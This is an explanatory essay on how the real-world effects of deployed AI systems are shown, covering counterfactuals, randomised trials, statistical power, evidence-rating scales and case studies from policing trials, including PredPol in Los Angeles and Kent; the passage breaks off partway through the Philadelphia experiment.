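# How deployed AI systems should be shown to work before and after rollout

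## What does it mean to show that a deployed AI system works?

Evaluation is the systematic study of whether a programme, treatment or tool does what its backers intend. Doctors, economists and criminologists developed its methods over decades, mostly by studying drugs, welfare schemes and police tactics. The same methods apply to AI systems in use, such as a score that helps a judge decide on bail, an alert that warns a nurse of sepsis, or a map used to send officers to particular streets. Developers usually test such systems by checking their answers against known cases. A good result is useful, but it doesn't show whether anyone is better off once the system is in use.

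Suppose a police force uses software that flags 100 city blocks as likely to have a burglary in the next month, and it sends extra patrols to all of them. Burglaries occur in 60 of those blocks, compared with about 5 in every 100 in the rest of the city, so the software has clearly identified dangerous places. But burglaries also occur in 60 of another 100 comparable flagged blocks that got no extra patrols, so the patrols had no effect even though the forecast was accurate.

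The flags are the system's output, or what the software itself produces. Patrol hours, arrests and minutes to arrival are process measures, which track activity on the way to a result. The outcome is what the force hoped to change in the world, in this case burglaries. The counterfactual is what would have happened in the same blocks without the system. Nobody can observe that directly, so the second hundred blocks stand in for it.

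HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's central guidance on evaluation, uses "output" more broadly, for anything a programme delivers or produces, so the patrols would also count as outputs. The narrower sense is more useful for software, because a police force can truthfully report thousands of flags and patrol hours without having prevented any burglaries.

Measured outcomes can also mislead. The force will count recorded burglaries, and residents who see more officers may report more of them. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, call this kind of substitute measure a proxy outcome. One of their examples is re-arrest, which is a poor measure of re-offending because it also depends on where the police are looking. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, raise a similar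 concern about digital services. Researchers tend to use whatever the platform already records, such as engagement with a health message, and they should give readers evidence that it is related to health.

### The average effect, and the half of it nobody sees

Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome of a block with the system and Y(0) for the outcome of that same block without it. Let Y be 1 if a burglary happens and 0 if it does not. The average effect is the mean outcome with the system minus the mean outcome without it:

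average effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the mean over all the blocks in question. In the example that is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. Had burglaries followed in only 45 of the patrolled blocks, it would have been −0.15, or 15 fewer burgled blocks per hundred.

A given block in a given month either gets the extra patrol or does not, so we can observe only one of its two possible outcomes. The same holds for a patient, a defendant or a pupil. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and every method of impact evaluation estimates the missing outcome from other data.

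A careless estimate of what would have happened otherwise can reverse the answer. Suppose a commander can patrol 100 of 200 flagged blocks and uses her knowledge of the streets to pick the worst. Without patrols, 75 of the blocks she picked would have had burglaries, compared with 45 of the other 100. The patrols reduce the 75 to 65. An analyst who compares 65 with 45 will conclude that patrols cause 20 extra burgled blocks per hundred, when they prevented 10.

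In a randomised trial, chance decides which blocks get the patrols, not the commander, so the two groups differ only by luck and by the patrols. This applies to things an analyst could have measured and adjusted for, such as last year's burglaries, and to things she could not, such as the commander's hunches. AI is easier to test this way than most public programmes. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* notes that digital delivery lets an organisation control who gets a system and when. The organisation can randomise access, the date of access, or who receives training and encouragement to use a tool that is open to everybody.

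Even in a randomised trial, officers may ignore the map. If they patrol only half of the blocks assigned to them, and patrols prevent burglaries in 10 of every hundred blocks they visit, then the effect of assignment is 5 per hundred and the effect of patrolling is 10 per hundred. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the two separately. The effect of assignment is the relevant one for deciding on rollout, because officers won't always follow the map after rollout either.

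Burglars may also move to other blocks. If the patrols push 10 burglaries out of the patrolled group and into the comparison group, the counts become 50 and 70. The trial then shows a reduction of 20 per hundred, even though the city has as many burglaries as before. The formula above assumes that treating one block doesn't affect the others, which is called no interference. Where this assumption looks doubtful, researchers can randomise whole districts, hospitals or schools, but they then have far fewer units to compare.

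Organisations often roll out a system without random assignment. A quasi-experiment can still estimate the system's effect by finding a credible comparison in how the rollout happened. For example, some districts may have got the system a year before others, or only cases above a certain score may have gone through it. Comparing the same place before and after launch can mislead, as Wilder and Zhou show with a hypothetical case. An organisation's outcomes are already improving when it installs a new system. Average outcomes are better after the launch than before it, so the system looks like a success, but they are worse than they would have been if the old trend had continued without it. The estimate is only credible if the chosen comparison fairly represents what would have happened without the system, and evaluators have to justify that with argument as well as calculation.

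### Luck, sample size and plans made in advance

Chance can make two groups of 100 blocks differ when patrols do nothing, or come out equal when patrols have an effect, so the zero in the opening example is only an estimate. A confidence interval expresses how far off that estimate could be. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals calculated from it would contain the true effect. With 60 burgled blocks in each group of 100, the interval runs from about 14 fewer burgled blocks per hundred to about 14 more. A report of this trial should therefore say that the patrols might have been quite useful or quite harmful. With 1,000 blocks in each group and the same rates, the interval shrinks to about 4 either way, and the report could fairly say that the patrols had little or no effect.

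Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose patrols truly cut the rate from 60 per hundred to 50, a reduction most police chiefs would welcome. At the conventional threshold for significance, a useless system would appear to have some effect one time in twenty. A trial with 100 blocks in each group has roughly a 30% chance of detecting the reduction at that threshold, and raising the chance to 80% takes nearly 400 blocks in each group. Low power also makes the effects that are detected look larger than they are. In the smaller trial, only a difference of about 14 per hundred or more would be significant, so any significant reduction must overstate the true reduction of 10.

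How much power a trial needs depends on the consequences of a mistake. HM Treasury advises larger samples where an intervention is expensive, hard to reverse or liable to do harm. The AI trial guidelines also recommend a stricter significance threshold of one in two hundred for novel claims about AI's effects, because the field is young and false positives would set bad precedents. In the burglary example, that raises the required sample from nearly 400 blocks per group to about 650. A small police force may not have 1,300 flagged blocks, and it would then have to pool its trial with other forces or accept a weaker conclusion.

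Pre-registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their question after seeing the results. Before collecting any data, they publish a plan that fixes the sample, the outcomes and the method of analysis. Without a plan, a team that measures twelve unrelated outcomes of a useless system has a 46% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the 5% level, and it can then report only that one. Many journals require pre-registration for field experiments. Machine-learning conferences do not, but Wilder and Zhou want them at least to require authors to state whether they pre-registered. Unplanned findings can still be valuable if readers know they were unplanned.

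### Trial conditions and ordinary use

Efficacy means that a system works under trial conditions, and effectiveness means that it works in ordinary use. Trials tend to have recently trained volunteers, a fixed version of the software and researchers available to help. Ordinary use involves staff turnover, software updates and busy periods. Strict adherence to protocol makes a trial's result trustworthy, but it can also make the result a poorer predictor of how the system will perform after the trial.

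With decision aids, a trial's result may also differ from the effect after rollout because the trial itself changes how people use the aid. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who sees a risk score on some cases and not on others, as in a typical trial. If she likes to be consistent, she may disregard a score that she sees only half the time, and the trial will understate the effect of showing it in every case. If instead she has limited capacity to act on "high risk" warnings, full rollout will double the warnings and she will start to ignore them, so the trial will overstate the effect. She may also lose trust as she watches the score make mistakes. Which of these models describes real judges is an empirical question. Under any of them, though, the trial's result depends partly on how many cases its designers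 choose to show with a score and how readily they set the score to trigger a warning.

After rollout, most organisations rely on monitoring, which continuously tracks how a system performs in use. Monitoring shows whether the software is running, whether officers follow the map and whether burglaries are rising or falling. It cannot show by itself whether the system caused a fall, since burglaries may be falling everywhere. For that an organisation needs an impact evaluation, which estimates whether, and by how much, the system changed outcomes compared with what would have happened without it. Monitoring supplies much of the data for this evaluation. If the impact evaluation finds no effect, a process evaluation, which examines how staff delivered the programme, can help establish whether patrols never arrived or arrived but deterred nobody, since the two problems need different remedies.

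### Three claims that people run together

The claim that an AI system "works" may mean that the model is accurate, that its users do better with it, or that the public is better off, and each of these meanings needs its own comparison.

| Claim | What to compare | In the burglary example |
|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate | Its outputs with what later happened, in cases it did not learn from | Flags with burglaries, in blocks without extra patrols |
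| Its users do better with it | Users who have the tool with similar users who lack it, on the quality or speed of their work | Burglars caught per shift by officers with and without the map |
| The public is better off | People or places under the system with similar ones outside it, on the outcome | Burglaries in flagged blocks with and without extra patrols |

The first claim is the easiest to support because it requires only suitable records, not an experiment. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so a test on its past customers may misjudge the model's accuracy for everyone else. Deployment can also distort the records. If patrols prevented burglaries where the software predicted them, fewer predictions would come true, and the software would look less accurate because the police had used it well.

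Accuracy does not establish the second claim. A benchmark tests a model on a fixed set of questions without human users, so a high score does not imply that people who use the model will do better at real tasks. They may ignore its advice, or follow it when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that even a tool that perfectly predicted how each person would respond to treatment might change no outcomes if decision-makers ignored it. They add that a weak predictor could conceivably help, by making decisions more consistent or bringing more oversight. Support for the second claim comes from trials that randomly assign people to work with or without the tool.

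Even users who follow an accurate forecast exactly can fail to help anybody, because the cases at highest risk may not be the ones that benefit most from intervention. Suppose burglars hit one block with 80% probability whether or not a patrol car passes, since they come in through a back alley. On another block the probability is 40%, and a patrol halves it. A correct ranking by risk sends the car to the first block, where it has no effect. In the notation above, the ranking uses the expected value of Y(0), but prevention depends on the expected difference between Y(1) and Y(0). Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to put the riskiest or neediest first anyway, as with scarce housing, but they want institutions to make that choice openly and examine what is lost by it.

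Not every system needs a trial of the third claim. If software reads postcodes and a machine sorts letters accordingly, accuracy is almost the same as the benefit. HM Treasury makes a similar exception for a project that pipes water to a village, because if people then spend less time fetching water, the cause is clear without a comparison group. The exception applies only where nothing else would have changed the outcome. It rarely covers a system whose output goes to a judge, a nurse or a patrol officer before it affects anyone else.

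Such a claim can be checked by writing it out in full, based on a template in the AI trial guidelines. For the imaginary police force, the full claim would be: "In flagged blocks of this city, assigning extra patrols changed the number of burgled blocks by 0 per hundred (95% interval: 14 fewer to 14 more) over one month, compared with ordinary patrols. Other cities would need their own evidence." A vendor's statement that its product "is 60% accurate and reduces crime" cannot be written this way because it gives no comparison, interval or period.

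### Stopping

This evidence is supposed to inform a decision to continue, change or stop using a system. Decommissioning means withdrawing a deployed system from use, whether by cancelling it, by declining to renew the contract or under a court order. Under a sunset rule, permission to use a system ends on a set date unless someone decides to renew it. In Britain, evaluation is already mandatory for regulations that contain a sunset clause or a duty to review. If nobody has evaluated a system, a sunset rule ends its use unless somebody makes the case for keeping it, whereas without the rule it stays in use until somebody makes the case for withdrawing it.

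## How did policing and public programmes come to rank evidence?

A sunset rule is only useful if people agree on what counts as a good case for renewal. Criminologists reached a rough agreement in the 1990s, after two decades of field experiments had contradicted much of what police officers, politicians and the public believed about preventing crime.

### Patrol cars in Kansas City

In the early 1970s American cities spent about $2 billion a year on uniformed patrol. The theory was that a marked car driving around a neighbourhood deters criminals and reassures residents. Some officers in Kansas City, Missouri, wanted to take time from patrol to spend on burglary and young offenders. They began to ask whether patrol achieved anything, and their department agreed to find out.

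*The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) describes how the police department sorted 15 beats into five groups of three similar beats. In each group, one beat kept its usual single patrol car, one got two to three times as much patrol as usual, and one got no routine patrol, so officers entered it only to answer calls. The first attempt failed within a month because the division was short of officers and some of them broke the rules. The second ran for a year from October 1972.

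Adding patrols did not reduce crime or fear of crime, and removing them did not increase either. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy at George Mason University later listed 195 statistical comparisons from the study in its *Neighborhood* entry, covering victim surveys, recorded crime, reporting rates and arrests. Six were statistically significant, fewer than the ten or so expected by chance at the conventional threshold.

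That result is less conclusive than it sounds. With only five beats in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Sherman and Cohn (1989), in *The Impact of Research on Legal Policy*, note that several researchers criticised it as too weak a test. Police cars also kept patrolling the edges of the beats that had lost their patrols, so burglars may not have noticed the change. And the result applies only to routine patrol. Sherman, Gottfredson and colleagues (1998), in *Preventing Crime*, cite later studies in which extra patrols reduced crime when police concentrated them on small, high-crime places.

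### Arrests in Minneapolis

In the early 1980s, many women's groups wanted police to make arrests in minor domestic assaults, many psychologists wanted them to mediate, and officers traditionally did as little as possible. Sherman and Berk (1984), in *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment*, gave officers pads of colour-coded report forms in random order. The colour of the top form determined whether the officer was to arrest the suspect, send him away for eight hours or give the couple advice. Researchers followed 314 cases for six months.

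According to police records, about 10% of suspects were violent again after an arrest, compared with 19% after advice and 24% after being sent away. Interviews with victims gave higher figures of 19%, 37% and 33%. The researchers managed to interview only 62% of the victims even once, and officers arrested 45 of the 222 suspects who had been randomly assigned to be advised or sent away.

Sherman and Berk advised police to make an arrest in most such cases, but wrote that it would be premature for states to make arrest compulsory. *Increased death rates of domestic violence victims from arresting vs. warning suspects* (Sherman and Harris, 2014) reports that over half of state legislatures made it compulsory during the 1980s. When Sherman and Cohn surveyed police departments in 117 cities, over a third of respondents said the experiment had influenced their policy.

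The US National Institute of Justice then paid for five more trials. Garner, Maxwell and Lee (2021), in *The Specific Deterrent Effects of Criminal Sanctions for Intimate Partner Violence*, summarise what each found about arrest:

| Trial | Repeat violence after arrest, from victim interviews | Repeat violence after arrest, from police records |
|---|---|---|
| Dade County | Lower (statistically significant) | Lower |
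| Colorado Springs | Lower | Lower |
| Omaha | Lower | Higher |
| Charlotte | Lower | Higher |
| Milwaukee | Higher | Higher |

Arrest probably reduces repeat violence on average, but by less than the Minneapolis trial suggested. Only one of the ten results in the table is statistically significant. *The Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence* (Maxwell, Garner and Fagan, 2001) pooled the individual cases and measured repeat violence in the same way everywhere. In the victim interviews, 36% of arrested suspects reoffended, compared with 48% of the others, a statistically significant difference. In police records, the reductions were much smaller, between 4% and 10%, and could have been due to chance.

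### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began giving visiting teenagers aggressive talks about prison life, including exaggerated stories of rape and murder, to frighten them out of crime. Scared Straight, a 1979 television documentary about the programme, reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. More than 30 American jurisdictions copied the programme.

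The film had no comparison group. The criminologist James Finckenauer then assigned 82 young people either to visit the prison or to receive no intervention. Within six months, 41% of the visitors had committed new offences, compared with 11% of the others. The remaining 89% of those who did not visit would also have counted as successes.

Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, found nine trials of programmes that took teenagers to visit prisons, with 946 participants. Across the seven trials with usable reoffending figures, the visits multiplied the odds of reoffending by about 1.7 (95% interval: 1.2 to 2.4). If 30 in every hundred teenagers would have reoffended anyway, that implies about 42 after a prison visit. The Michigan Department of Corrections had seen signs of this in 1967,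 when 43% of the boys it sent on prison tours reoffended, compared with 17% of those it did not send. The department recorded the result in a brief internal report but gave the difference little emphasis.

In an Illinois trial, the teenagers, their parents and their teachers unanimously supported the programme. Yet 17% of the participants had contact with the police again, compared with 12% of the teenagers who did not take part. That difference could have been due to chance, but the unanimous support was not evidence that the programme worked.

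### The Maryland scale

In 1996 Congress ordered an independent review of the crime prevention programmes that the Department of Justice was funding. A University of Maryland team led by Lawrence Sherman, who had also run the Minneapolis experiment, had six months to complete it. The team examined more than 500 evaluations of very uneven quality, so it devised a five-point scale, now called the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, to rate how convincingly each study separated a programme's effect from other explanations.

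The table applies the scale to an imaginary AI system that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The outcome is deaths from sepsis.

| Level | What the study needs | An imaginary study of the sepsis alert | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A correlation at one point in time | Hospitals with the alert have fewer deaths this year than hospitals without it | Richer hospitals may buy more software and also have more nurses |
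| 2 | A clear before and after, or a comparison group that may not be comparable | Deaths at one hospital fall after it installs the alert | The hospital may have changed its antibiotic rules in the same month |
| 3 | Comparable units with and without the programme | Deaths fall more at that hospital than at a similar one nearby | One of the two may have lost its best intensive-care doctor |
| 4 | Many units with and without it, with adjustment for other differences | Deaths fall more in 20 hospitals with the alert than in 20 without, after adjustment for patients' age and illness | Hospitals that chose the alert may be better run in ways nobody recorded |
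| 5 | Random assignment | A lottery decides which 20 of 40 hospitals get the alert this year | Luck, missing data, or staff who ignore the lottery |

The team listed a type of programme under "what works" if at least two studies at level 3 or above found a statistically significant benefit and most of the remaining evidence agreed. It listed a type under "what doesn't work" if the same amount of evidence showed that it was ineffective. A type was "promising" if one study at level 3 or above was favourable and most of the other evidence supported it, and everything else was "unknown". Sherman and colleagues had considered requiring two randomised trials, but this would have left them with very little to tell Congress. With the lower threshold, they listed 15 types of programme as working, 23 as not working and 30 as promising. Welsh, Farrington and colleagues summarise a 2002 update, based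 on nearly 700 evaluations, which listed 29 types as working and 25 as not working.

A serious weakness of the rule is that it counts studies without weighting them by size, so two studies with low statistical power could put a useful programme on the wrong list. The domestic violence trials show how this might happen, since their separate results looked inconsistent until Maxwell and colleagues pooled them.

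### Reviews and registries

The Campbell Collaboration, an international research network founded in 2000, publishes reviews that pool studies of social programmes, as its older sister organisation Cochrane does in medicine. Reviewers state in advance which studies will qualify, search for all of them, and combine the results, giving larger studies more weight. They include unpublished studies because journals are more likely to publish positive findings. Petrosino and colleagues reviewed Scared Straight for both organisations. For Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, they narrowed 487 search results to 30 evaluation reports, then 11 possible trials, and finally nine. Without unpublished reports, the review would have missed the Michigan result from 1967.

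Several organisations publish quick guides for readers, such as police chiefs, who may not have time to read a whole review. CEBCP's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix* plots individual studies on a grid, according to whom or what the police targeted and how. A study qualifies only if it has a credible comparison group and tests for an effect on crime or disorder. CEBCP then grades it as moderately rigorous, rigorous or very rigorous, grades that roughly match levels 3 to 5 of the Maryland scale. In Britain, *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*, from the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth, applies the scale to economic policy. The centre's reviews shortlist only evaluations that could score at least 3.

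Registries rate whole programmes. Reviewers for CrimeSolutions, a registry the US Department of Justice opened in 2011, scored the strongest studies of each programme and labelled the programme "effective", "promising" or "no effects". Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development, at the University of Colorado Boulder, is stricter. Its "model" programmes need two good randomised trials, or one such trial and one good quasi-experiment, and the benefit must last at least a year after the programme ends.

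Any such rating is only as current as the studies behind it. The last search for the Scared Straight review, in December 2011, found no new trials, so the review's conclusion still depends on programmes that ran between 1967 and 1992. Evidence this old is probably good enough for prison visits, which have changed little, but it would be a much bigger problem for software that changes every few months.

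### Does a result from one city hold in another?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton are the best-known critics of this way of ranking evidence. In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), they argue that a trial estimates the average effect on its participants, and that applying the result elsewhere requires knowledge the trial does not supply. Cartwright often cites class sizes as an example. A randomised trial in Tennessee in the 1980s found that children learned more in smaller classes. California cut class sizes statewide in 1996, but it had too few qualified teachers and classrooms to do this well, and the results were disappointing.

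An average can also hide opposite effects. Sherman and Harris describe the replications as showing that arrest reduced reoffending among suspects with jobs, but in some cities doubled it among those without. Suppose, with invented numbers, that arrest prevents 10 repeat assaults per hundred employed suspects and causes 10 per hundred unemployed ones. In a city where 70% of suspects have jobs, the average effect is

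0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × (+10) = −4

or 4 fewer assaults per hundred arrests. In a city where only 30% have jobs, it is 4 more. Flawless trials in the two cities would reach opposite conclusions, and both would be right. The Maryland team put arrest on both of its lists for this reason, as something that worked for employed suspects and backfired for unemployed ones.

Defenders of trials mostly accept that a result from one place may not hold in another. Sherman and colleagues called the lack of a standard way to judge whether a result will generalise the weakest part of their system, and proposed repeating trials in different places. This can give reassuring results, as when Maxwell and colleagues found that the average benefit of arrest did not differ significantly between the five cities, even though the rates of repeat violence did. Defenders also point out that weaker studies, such as before-and-after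 comparisons, are just as hard to apply elsewhere and may be wrong even about the city they came from.

I think both sides are right, and the practical lesson is to check the conditions a result depended on. A sepsis alert that saved lives in a trial may have worked because a nurse was free to respond within minutes. A hospital where no nurse can respond that quickly has little reason to expect the same benefit.

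### Why did it work, and was the trial any good?

Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley, British social scientists, made a related objection in *Realistic Evaluation* (1997), arguing that evaluators should ask what works for whom, in what circumstances and through which mechanism. Cameras in a car park, for example, might help police catch thieves, scare thieves away, or attract more drivers whose presence deters theft. Where else cameras will succeed depends on which explanation is right, and an average effect on car crime cannot show which one is.

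Trials can collect evidence about why an intervention works, but that evidence isn't necessarily randomised. In Minneapolis, victims reported repeat violence in about 9% of cases when they felt that the arresting officers had listened to them, and in 26% when they did not. Listening may have helped, but nobody assigned officers to listen, and they may have found it easier in calmer households.

A decision to stop a programme may need less explanation than a decision to copy it. MMU PERU's *Scared Straight programmes*, a summary from an evaluation unit at Manchester Metropolitan University, notes that it is still unclear why the programmes increase offending. An official can reasonably cancel the prison visits without knowing the reason, but someone designing a better programme for the same teenagers would want to know it.

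Tilley later helped develop a rating system called EMMIE, which the College of Policing adopted for its guide to crime reduction in England and Wales. The letters stand for effect, mechanism, moderators (the conditions that change the effect), implementation and economic cost. EMMIE rates the evidence on each separately, so a strong trial can score well on effect while its mechanism rating shows that evidence is missing.

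A third complaint is that ranking studies by their design can place a badly run trial too high. Finckenauer's study of Scared Straight was designed as a randomised trial, but only eight of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers followed the assignments correctly. A trial in Virginia had lost 55% of its participants after a year. A careful quasi-experiment could well be more trustworthy than either.

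In practice, good reviewers consider more than a study's label. The Maryland team also considered missing data and statistical power when it scored a study. Petrosino and colleagues repeated their analysis without Finckenauer's trial, and the odds ratio for harm fell from 1.7 to about 1.5 but remained statistically significant. CEBCP grades the Kansas City experiment as only moderately rigorous, despite its random assignment. The complaint is much fairer against people who cite only a study's level on the scale.

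### Money, sellers and harm

Even a well-run trial deserves less trust if the people who ran it profit from the result. R Street, an American think tank, notes that several researchers who wrote the most favourable study of PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting product, had a financial stake in the product. That is a good reason to want an independent study, though the finding may still be true. Blueprints reserves its highest rating, "model plus", for programmes with a successful evaluation by researchers who have no financial interest in the programme and are not on its developer's team.

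The extra work a system creates can also affect how evaluators judge it, even when it works as designed. St. Louis installed sensors that detect gunfire and alert the police. According to CEBCP's *Neighborhood* entry on a 2021 evaluation, officers opened a case after only 0.9% of these alerts, compared with 7.6% of residents' calls about gunshots. The sensors did not significantly reduce crime, but they gave officers many more calls to answer.

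The standards have been weakest at accounting for harm. Congress asked the Maryland team about crime, so the team generally disregarded other costs and benefits. CEBCP leaves out studies that measure only police use of force or public trust in the police. A tactic could therefore earn a good rating for reducing burglary even if it did harm that no qualifying study had to measure.

Sherman and Harris looked for such damage in Milwaukee, 23 years after the domestic violence trial there. They searched death records for all 1,125 victims and found that 9.3% had died where police had arrested the partner, compared with 5.7% where police had only given a warning. Only three of the 91 deaths were murders, and most were from heart disease and other illnesses. The result is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from a 2% increase in the risk of death to a 163% increase, and Sherman and Harris call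 for replication. But if it is right, a policy that many states adopted to protect victims shortened some of their lives, and six months of data on repeat assaults could not have shown this.

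## Did predictive policing reduce crime in randomised trials?

Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts to decide where, or against whom, the police should act. Between 2011 and 2016, police in Shreveport, Los Angeles and Philadelphia tested maps that forecast where burglaries were likely, in trials that randomised districts or days. None of these trials tested forecasts about individual people.

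The control group's policing matters a great deal in these trials because police forces already send extra patrols to places with a lot of recent crime. Earlier studies had found that this can reduce crime, so a forecast is worth paying for only if it leads officers to better places than they would have chosen without it.

### Shreveport

In 2012 the police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, forecast property crime with a model its own analysts had built. The National Institute of Justice paid for the trial, and RAND, an American research institute, published an independent evaluation in 2014.

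The analysts divided districts into cells 400 feet on a side, about the size of a city block. They then estimated each cell's chance of at least one burglary or theft in the next month, using seven inputs that included recent property crimes, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the presence of residents on probation or parole. They coloured cells orange on the map if the estimated chance was 40% to 60%, and red if it was above 60%. When they checked the model against the second half of 2011, the coloured cells contained 48% of property crimes. But a red cell had a crime in a given month only 25% of the time, even though its estimated chance was above 60%.

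Six of the city's 13 districts took part, four with high crime and two with moderate crime. The department randomly assigned half of each group to use the forecasts. The other three districts carried on as usual, which also involved overtime operations against property crime, aimed at places where crimes had recently clustered. Over 29 weeks their officers spent about 6,000 hours on these operations, compared with about 5,200 in the forecast districts. The trial therefore compared two ways of choosing where to send extra patrols.

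RAND found no statistical evidence that the forecasts reduced crime. Districts with the forecasts had about 40 fewer property crimes each than in the same months of 2011, and districts without them had about 24 fewer. The 95% interval around that difference of 16, calculated from RAND's standard error, runs from about 120 fewer crimes per district to about 90 more. A district had about 300 crimes during the trial, so the result is compatible with a large reduction in crime or a considerable increase.

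The department produced the maps as planned, but the patrols did not follow the plan. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers should do in the highlighted cells, but never did. In two districts under the same command, pairs of officers who did not have to answer routine calls stopped people for minor violations and asked them about local burglaries. In the third district, officers kept answering calls and concentrated on truancy and drugs. Patrol hours fell from about 1,200 a month over the summer to about 400 from September onwards. Illness, injuries and holidays left the shared command short of officers. In the third district, officers preferred other overtime work, and too few of the available cars had air conditioning.

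Over the first four months, property crime in the two districts under the same command fell by 35% relative to their control districts. RAND advises caution in treating this as evidence that the programme worked while the police took it seriously. The comparison was not part of the randomised design, and crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much several times in the previous five years. Much of the apparent benefit also came in September, after patrol hours had collapsed. In November and December the forecast districts did worse than their controls, where police were by then running many more operations to prevent thefts of holiday presents.

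RAND estimates that the forecast districts spent about $193,000 on labour and vehicles, 9% less than the control districts' $211,000. Under other assumptions the saving was between 6% and 10%. This is weak evidence that forecasts make policing cheaper. The saving came from officers working fewer hours, partly because commanders could not find people to work more. RAND also had no records of hours before the trial, so it could not check whether the control districts normally used more overtime.

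### Los Angeles and Kent

PredPol, which became the most widely used forecasting product in the United States, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. It treats a burglary as something that temporarily raises the risk of more burglaries nearby. For each box of 150 by 150 metres, the expected rate of crime at time t is

rate = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the box's background rate, estimated from the past year, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the box at times tᵢ. Each crime adds some risk, which fades at a speed set by ω. On average, one crime triggers θ others. The software ranks the boxes by this rate and displays the top 20.

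*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared these boxes with the same number chosen by police crime analysts. The table's accuracy figures for each map come from shifts when officers did not have that map, since successful patrols would prevent some of the predicted crimes. In Kent, England, officers never received either map, so the study there tested only accuracy.

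| Place | Share of crimes in the algorithm's boxes | Share in the analyst's boxes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 1.4 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| Southwest Division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.2 |

The boxes covered about 0.1% of the land in Kent and 1.3% in Southwest, so both methods did much better than chance. Even so, over 90% of crimes happened outside the algorithm's boxes.

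The algorithm's advantage also depends on how the analysts it was compared with chose their boxes. In Los Angeles they mostly placed them on the past week's crimes, and only 27% of their boxes were in the same place the next day. The algorithm could move its boxes twice a day, but it repeated 97% of them the next day and 62% a month later. This suggests that much of its advantage came from choosing places that had been dangerous for a long time. A simple map of the past year's crime might have given much of the same advantage, but the trial did not include one. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests on historical data, though, in which similar models beat standard maps.

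The patrol trial took place in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Because the dangerous places changed, the researchers randomised days rather than fixed sets of blocks. Each day the analyst and the algorithm separately produced a map, and a random number determined which one officers got for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers were to spend any spare time in the boxes on the map and use their own judgement there. After discarding days when the analyst was absent, the researchers had 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

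This design is clever because the same officers work the same streets under both conditions. Its main weakness is that a patrol on Monday might still deter burglars on Tuesday, when officers have the other map. Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that such effects last only a couple of hours, but suggest that future trials randomise weeks or leave gaps between conditions.

Mohler and colleagues based their headline result, a 7.4% reduction in crime, on how daily crime varied with the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not on a comparison of algorithm days with analyst days. On algorithm days, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that implies 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, out of about 58, than with no patrols in the boxes.

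The trial randomised which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers patrolled the boxes when they had time, and they had less on days with many calls. A busy day could therefore have more crime and fewer patrol minutes even if the patrols prevented no crime.

The same calculation for analyst days gives a reduction of 3.5%, which is not statistically significant. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) acknowledge this in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, a later analysis of the same trial.

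In the published counts, Foothill Division averaged 5.6 crimes a day with both the algorithm's map and the analyst's, and Southwest averaged 8.4 with both. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Overall, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days. The 95% interval, which allows only for chance in the counts, runs from about 7% lower to 5% higher. This comparison is the more trustworthy of the two because it uses the random assignment. It gives little reason to think that switching from an analyst's map to the algorithm's reduced crime.

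### Who ran the trial?

Five of the seven researchers on the Los Angeles and Kent paper had roles at PredPol, the company selling the forecasts. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded it, and Martin Short, Andrea Bertozzi and George Tita sat on its board of advisors. The other two researchers worked for the police forces in the study. The paper discloses the company ties in its acknowledgements.

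The random assignment was sound, and counting crimes inside boxes leaves little room for judgement. Choosing which analysis to emphasise leaves much more room, and here the emphasis favoured the product. The abstract reports the 7.4% from the patrol-minutes analysis but does not directly compare total crime on the two kinds of day. The paper also projects that Los Angeles would save about $17 million a year by using the algorithm, but that is relative to having no patrols in the boxes. By the same method, the analysts' maps would save about $8 million. A police chief deciding whether to buy the software needs to know how much more it would save than the analysts' maps, and the trial could not establish that it would save any more.

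### Philadelphia

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) examines what officers should do once they have a forecast. The police used HunchLab, a commercial product in which the researchers declared no financial interest.

They left out the airport and the district with the least crime, which left 20 police districts. They sorted these into five groups of four, according to crime, income and racial composition, and randomly assigned one district in each group to each of four conditions:

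- In control districts, staff had no access to the forecasts and policed as usual.
- In awareness districts, officers heard about the forecast areas at roll-call and paid attention to them when they could.
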